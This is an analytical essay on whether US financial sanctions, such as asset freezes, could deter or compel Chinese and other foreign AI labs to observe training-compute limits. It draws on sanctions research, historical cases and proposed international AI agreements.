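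The historian Nicholas Mulder warns that the threat of sanctions can encourage conquest, a worse outcome than refusal. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), he argues that this threat pushed Germany, Italy and Japan in the 1930s to seek supplies that no one could cut off. Germany, for example, stepped up synthetic fuel production after the League of Nations sanctioned Italy for invading Ethiopia. The search for secure supplies also gave these governments another reason to conquer territory. Critics can fairly reply that all three planned conquest anyway, so weaker sanctions might have made their wars easier.

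In the best-known case, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States in July 1941, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Roosevelt did not announce an oil embargo, and Japan could still apply for export licences. But it also needed permission to spend its frozen dollars, and a committee that included Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, never gave it. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt had wanted a complete cut-off, but he did not reverse it when he learned of it. Japan had less than two years' supply of oil left when it attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

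A freeze on one AI developer would be far less dangerous, because it would not threaten to immobilise China's navy and because both countries now have nuclear weapons, which give them strong reasons to avoid war. Chips are more like oil than dollars are, because China can't yet make enough good ones, and most of the world's best come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims.

The role of Acheson's committee is more relevant, because officials turned a flexible measure into a total one by withholding permissions. Over-compliance by banks could do the same today without anyone in Washington deciding to. If OFAC listed one lab and foreign banks then dropped every Chinese AI company, Beijing might see an attack on the whole industry and respond accordingly.

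### Talks on AI safety

Financial sanctions could also damage talks between the US and China about the dangers of AI. Beijing has often suspended talks in retaliation. It broke off climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

The United States put General Li Shangfu under blocking sanctions in 2018 for buying Russian weapons. After he became China's defence minister in 2023, China refused a meeting between him and his American counterpart, and the sanctions were widely seen as a reason. Governments can get around such obstacles if they want to. China had sanctioned Rubio when he was a senator, but it let him attend the May 2026 summit after reportedly changing a character in the Chinese spelling of his name, according to Steptoe.

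US-China talks on AI have continued despite milder US measures. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese side complained about US restrictions. Six months later, Xi and President Biden still agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the end of its protest in October 2026, Beijing said it hoped Washington would "make good use" of the China-US AI dialogue, so it was not threatening to leave it. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

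None of this shows what would happen if Washington froze the assets of a leading lab. Such a freeze could remove some of the most useful people from the discussion even if the governments kept talking. In May 2019, after the US added Huawei to the Entity List, the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the US government clarified the rules. The SDN List is much stricter, and an American university might well cancel a safety workshop with a listed lab before asking OFAC whether it was allowed.

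### Would sanctions make developers race harder?

A freeze might slow a Chinese lab but also make both sides more determined to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, offers a simple model of this trade-off. Two teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*, its level of safety. If both teams know the size of the lead, Δ, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Here *e* is the teams' enmity, which measures how bad each would find a safe victory by the other.

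The formula follows from what the second team is willing to do. If the leader is too careful, a second team that dislikes losing enough will overtake it by cutting precautions. The leader therefore takes just enough risk to make overtaking unattractive.

Suppose Δ is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If sanctions widen the lead to 0.4 and change nothing else, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk halves. But if they also raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5 and the risk grows to 50%. In this model, sanctions reduce the danger only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure enmity between AI developers.)

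The model leaves out a good deal, including that developers don't know exactly how far apart they are and that a trailing lab can also cause harm. Still, it helps explain why reasonable people disagree about slowing China down. Those who favour it usually expect a longer lead to give American developers time for precautions. But the lead helps only if they use the time to take them, and competition among American companies may prevent that, however far behind Chinese developers are.

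A dollar freeze looks like a poor way to get the benefit in the model. It would probably add little to the American lead, because export controls already restrict the chips that matter most, and it would be a very visible attack on a company that many Chinese people admire. But American controls have already given Beijing strong reasons to build its own chips and support its own labs, so one more sanction might not make it try much harder.

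## Could financial sanctions hold a foreign developer to a safety rule or a pause?

Suppose a rule capped the computing used to train any AI model. The US Treasury could freeze a lab's dollars so that the lab can't afford as much computing (denial). It could threaten a freeze so that the lab never starts a forbidden training run (deterrence). Or it could freeze the dollars after a breach until the lab or its government accepts the rule (compulsion).

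A lab without chips can't train, so denial can work without changing anyone's mind. Compulsion has to change the mind of whoever makes the decision, which for a leading Chinese lab would probably be the Chinese government. Deterrence depends on what the lab expects, including how likely the US government is to catch a violation and whether the lab's own government would cover its losses.

### How often do sanctions change a government's policy?

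In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, the economist Gary Hufbauer counts about a third of 224 sanctions episodes between 1914 and 2014 as successes. His count extends the one in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues. An episode is a success if, in the researchers' judgement, the country imposing sanctions got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially to that.

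| Episodes | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cordial relations before the sanctions | 46% |
| Neutral relations | 33% |
| Antagonistic relations | 18% |
| Democratic target | 47% |
| Autocratic target | 27% |
| United States alone, since 1970 | 20% (11 of 54) |
| United States with other countries, since 1970 | 44% (25 of 57) |

Sanctions have also succeeded less often when the demand was larger. Since 1970, they have succeeded in 16 of 35 episodes with modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, but in 15 of 53 aimed at weakening an army, stopping a military adventure or changing some other major policy. (Hufbauer's text gives the second rate as 22%, but 15 of 53 is 28%.) A limit on training at the world's leading labs would be a major demand.

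Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier version of the count, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the successes. Pape argued that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others. In another eight there was no evidence that the target had conceded, six were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the original study, disputed Pape's recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Pape wanted to know what sanctions achieve by themselves, so he doesn't count cases where they worked alongside a military threat. He also leaves out trade disputes. He would count an American threat against China over human rights as a sanction, but would treat one over copyright as part of a trade war. Sanctions for copying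 AI models might therefore fall outside Pape's count, while sanctions to enforce a training limit would fall inside it, where the record is worst.

Both counts give little information about threats, which may work without sanctions being imposed. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) collected 1,412 cases, including 567 in which a government only made a threat. The target gave in at least partly in 27% of all cases. Counting negotiated settlements as successes and excluding cases with no known outcome raises the rate to 56%, though in a settlement the country making the threat usually gives something up too. Of the 576 successes under this broader definition, 262 came before any sanctions took effect.

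These figures probably overstate how well threats work against a rival. Nearly half of the cases are trade disputes, and 71 come from a single American campaign to make countries exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court. On the other hand, the data leave out countries that a standing threat deters from the start. If a law threatens sanctions for nuclear proliferation, for example, a country enters the data only when it breaks that law. A clear rule on AI training could also deter violations without this kind of data showing it.

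Research on UN sanctions comes closest to separating the aims. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, report that UN sanctions aimed at particular people, groups or goods changed the target's behaviour 10% of the time, but succeeded 27% of the time in constraining the target or sending a signal. The sample is small, since the database described in *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* has only 56 episodes, and many targets were armed groups fighting for survival. An AI lab has more to lose and more ways to compromise than they did. Still, the gap is a good reason not to use the success rate for compulsion to judge denial, or the reverse.

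### What sanctions do to a company

*The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017) compared firms that the United States and the European Union sanctioned after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 with other firms in the same country and industry, before and after the sanctions. This comparison separates the effect of the sanctions from shocks that hit a whole industry, such as the fall in the oil price. On average, a sanctioned firm lost about a quarter of its revenue, more than half of the value of its assets and a third of its employees relative to its peers.

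But firms that the Russian government had officially designated as strategic largely escaped these losses. The state helped some sanctioned firms with contracts, loan guarantees and tax breaks, which shifted much of the cost from the firms to the government. In a later presentation also called *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn (2022) estimated the sanctioned firms' losses at roughly $95 billion and the extra cost of shielding strategic ones at $77 billion.

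Ahn acknowledges that the gap between sanctioned firms and their unsanctioned competitors exaggerates the damage if customers moved from one to the other, and understates it if banks avoided the whole industry. The University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023) describes milder effects, with modest losses that lasted only until companies had reorganised their subsidiaries, found new suppliers or obtained government help. Russia kept Crimea, and Ahn and Ludema didn't test whether the sanctions changed Russian policy.

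The most useful result for denial is Ahn's finding that the damage was much greater in industries that relied on Western services such as finance and technology, which are hard to replace. A lab that rents Nvidia chips abroad seems similarly exposed, though one that a government considers strategic seems more like the firms that escaped the damage.

### What would the rule say, and how would anyone know?

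The United States has no AI training limit of its own to enforce. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Unless such a bill becomes law, a president would have to set the limit by emergency order, which would be legally riskier.

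The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause catastrophe, has published a draft agreement to limit AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

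Payments would be a poor way to detect a breach. If each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a cautious guess, the hypothetical lab with 8,000 B300 chips in Malaysia would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 35 hours. At the rental price used earlier, that computing would cost $2 million, or 5% of the lab's monthly bill. The lab's bank would see the same $42 million leave every month whether the lab used the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

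Someone would therefore have to monitor the chips. The MIRI draft would put every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen of those chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making violations much harder, for example by making a forbidden run take over 100 times as long. The 35-hour run would then last almost five months, which would give inspectors time to find it. Martin and Kelly also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI.

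Research is harder to watch, because a better training method may need only a few people and a modest amount of computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the choice of inspector affects both security and political support, and that countries won't trust each other to police themselves. An OFAC finding based on secret American intelligence would convince few people in Beijing and perhaps few in Kuala Lumpur.

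### Sanctions are slow, but training is fast

In Hufbauer's data, successful sanctions episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5. Biersteker and van Bergeijk give a somewhat more encouraging picture, with about 40% of successes coming in the first year. Even a year is long enough for a lab to train and release several models, so sanctions imposed after a breach would usually work too late to stop the training run in question. The threat of sanctions is therefore better suited to deterring a breach of a training limit than sanctions are to reversing one.

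Deterrence is also easy to undermine. Suppose a lab expects a forbidden model to earn it $300 million, and a freeze would cost it $500 million. It should obey if it thinks the chance of being punished is above 60%. If its government promises to cover half of the loss, the freeze would cost it only $250 million, and it should break the rule even if punishment is certain. (The numbers are invented, and managers also worry about travel bans and arrest.)

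Announcing the threat early can also weaken the sanctions. Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out that sanctions do the most damage when the target doesn't expect them, because otherwise it stockpiles and finds other suppliers. A published rule gives warning, so a lab that planned to break it could first move its money into yuan and its training onto Chinese chips.

### What would end the sanctions?

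The Cato Institute (2019), a think tank sceptical of sanctions, recommends clear demands that the target's government can accept politically, and immediate relief once it meets them. Such demands are hard to write for AI because, while Iran could meet a demand of the 2015 nuclear agreement by reducing its uranium stock, a lab that deletes a model can't prove that no copy survives. If the lab has already published the weights, deleting its own copy achieves nothing.

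A workable demand would have to concern future conduct. The Treasury could promise to lift the freeze once the lab had moved its chips to a monitored site and passed, say, two inspections. It could also issue a general licence from the start that let anyone deal with a lab holding a valid inspection certificate. Banks, which are good at checking documents, would then not have to guess what a lab is training. This might also reduce over-compliance. Ahn warns that the target has less reason to change its behaviour if relief brings little economic benefit, and European banks' refusal to return to Iran in 2016 shows how relief can fail to bring that benefit.

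The harder problem is that a Chinese lab needs Beijing's permission more than Washington's. According to Sun, a company can't legally offer generative AI to the Chinese public until the authorities have registered its service. Applicants submit a security assessment of more than 100 pages, which covers where their training data came from. The authorities had registered 748 services by the end of 2025. A lab that let American inspectors into its data centre against the Chinese government's wishes could lose its home market.

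The same system would make a limit much easier to enforce if Beijing agreed with it. Chinese regulators could add a question about computing to a form that companies already fill in, without having to freeze anyone's dollars.

### Alone, with allies or with China

Unilateral sanctions succeed less often than multilateral ones. Hufbauer's figures show this gap, and Morgan and colleagues, using their strict definition of success, found that 51% of multilateral cases succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. Some of the difference is a selection effect, because governments are more willing to join when the demand is reasonable and the target is weak. Hufbauer doubts that a larger coalition makes success more likely, since members tend to weaken the measures. In a reply to Hufbauer, Daniel Drezner says coalitions do better when an international institution backs them, because the target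 no longer expects them to break up.

A single country that stays outside can greatly weaken sanctions. Bryan Early, another of Hufbauer's respondents, studied nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. If even one country greatly expanded its trade with the target, the sanctions were 30% less likely to succeed in a given year. Close American allies were more likely than other countries to do this. Early also found that the European Union was good at getting its members to comply with the sanctions it imposed, while the UN, with many more members, found this harder.

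European and Asian allies could help restrain a Chinese lab by cutting off its access to euros and to data centres outside China. They couldn't stop it from using yuan or buying from Chinese suppliers. The UN Security Council could in principle require every country to cut the lab off, but China has a veto there.

An agreement that included China would change whom the sanctions targeted. Under the draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, which decides unanimously. If the council confirmed a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. A country accused of cheating could presumably veto such a finding. Another article of the agreement therefore lets members use trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and, as a last resort, cyber or military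 attacks when there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence.

Sanctions between the agreement's two founders, the United States and China, would have the usual problems of sanctions between rivals, but sanctions against other countries would be much stronger. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join willingly and mention economic sanctions as a way to persuade the rest. A developer in a third country would then face losing access to dollars, yuan, and both American and Chinese chips at once, with no equivalent of Bank of Kunlun to turn to. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

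### Can a country that is racing punish others for racing?

A limit that applied only to foreign developers would look like an attempt to protect the American lead. Beijing would have no reason to believe that safety was the motive while American labs trained larger models every few months, and allies would have less reason to help. A president could also drop the demand in exchange for a trade deal, so a lab might wait for that instead of complying.

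Unequal rules sometimes hold. The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons while pressing other countries not to build any, and Hufbauer credits the threat of sanctions alone with stopping South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Both countries depended on American protection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered its members access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament, so the rule was not entirely one-sided.

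Reciprocal limits would answer most of the objection. In the earlier example based on Drezner's theory, the target, a rival, refused to concede because it counted conceding as a loss of 12 and holding out as a loss of 9. If both sides gave up 8, the target would count half of its opponent's loss as a gain, so it would see the deal as a loss of only 4 and should accept.

By the same arithmetic, the mutual limit is less attractive to Washington. It came out 3 ahead by imposing sanctions that failed and would lose 4 from the limit, so it should prefer the sanctions unless it thinks the limit would reduce a danger to itself by enough to make up the difference. Whether American leaders believe AI is dangerous may matter more than how well they design the sanctions.

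Pausing first would show that the United States is serious, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Washington could avoid this by adopting a limit that takes effect when China adopts the same one. It would then have to accept for American labs what it demands of Chinese ones. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve monitored training runs.

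### Which developers might comply?

Sanctions are least likely to compel a Chinese lab with strong state backing. Sanctions against autocracies and old adversaries have usually failed, and the state can shield a firm it considers strategic. In the earlier budget, moving from Nvidia to Chinese chips added $252 million a year to the hypothetical lab's costs, which the Chinese government could easily pay. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that sanctions succeeded almost half the time when trade between the two countries exceeded 10% of the target's output, but China's goods trade with the United States was only about 2% of its output in 2025.

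Drezner would probably object to treating all autocracies alike. In the 2014 reply to Hufbauer, Drezner argued that authoritarian governments whose leaders answer to a civilian elite, such as China's, avoid risk about as much as democracies do. Xi Jinping has gathered considerably more personal power since then.

A privately funded start-up such as Moonshot has more to fear, because it needs foreign customers and computing and can't count on a rescue. A credible threat might persuade its investors and data-centre operators to insist that it stay below a limit, even if the founders would rather not. Actual sanctions could backfire. If the company ran out of money, Alibaba or another large firm could hire its engineers, who would then carry on under an employer that the US government is more reluctant to punish. OFAC's 50 percent rule extends sanctions on the basis of ownership, so hiring the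 engineers would not bring the new employer under it.

Developers in friendly countries are the most likely to comply because, as Drezner's theory predicts, allies give in more easily than rivals. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* cites the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States used financial pressure against Britain and France after they attacked Egypt. Britain was short of dollars to defend the pound and soon agreed to a ceasefire.

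A currency peg creates a similar weakness. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has to supply dollars at a fixed rate, so sanctions on a large company close to the state, such as G42, could make investors nervous about the currency as well as the company. This is an inference from how pegs work, because the studies above don't report separate success rates for countries with pegs. The euro protects France, and so does the size of the European Union, which could retaliate if Washington froze Mistral's dollars. In both countries, an official request with an implied threat to withhold the next shipment of Nvidia chips would probably achieve as much as a freeze and do less harm to the alliance.
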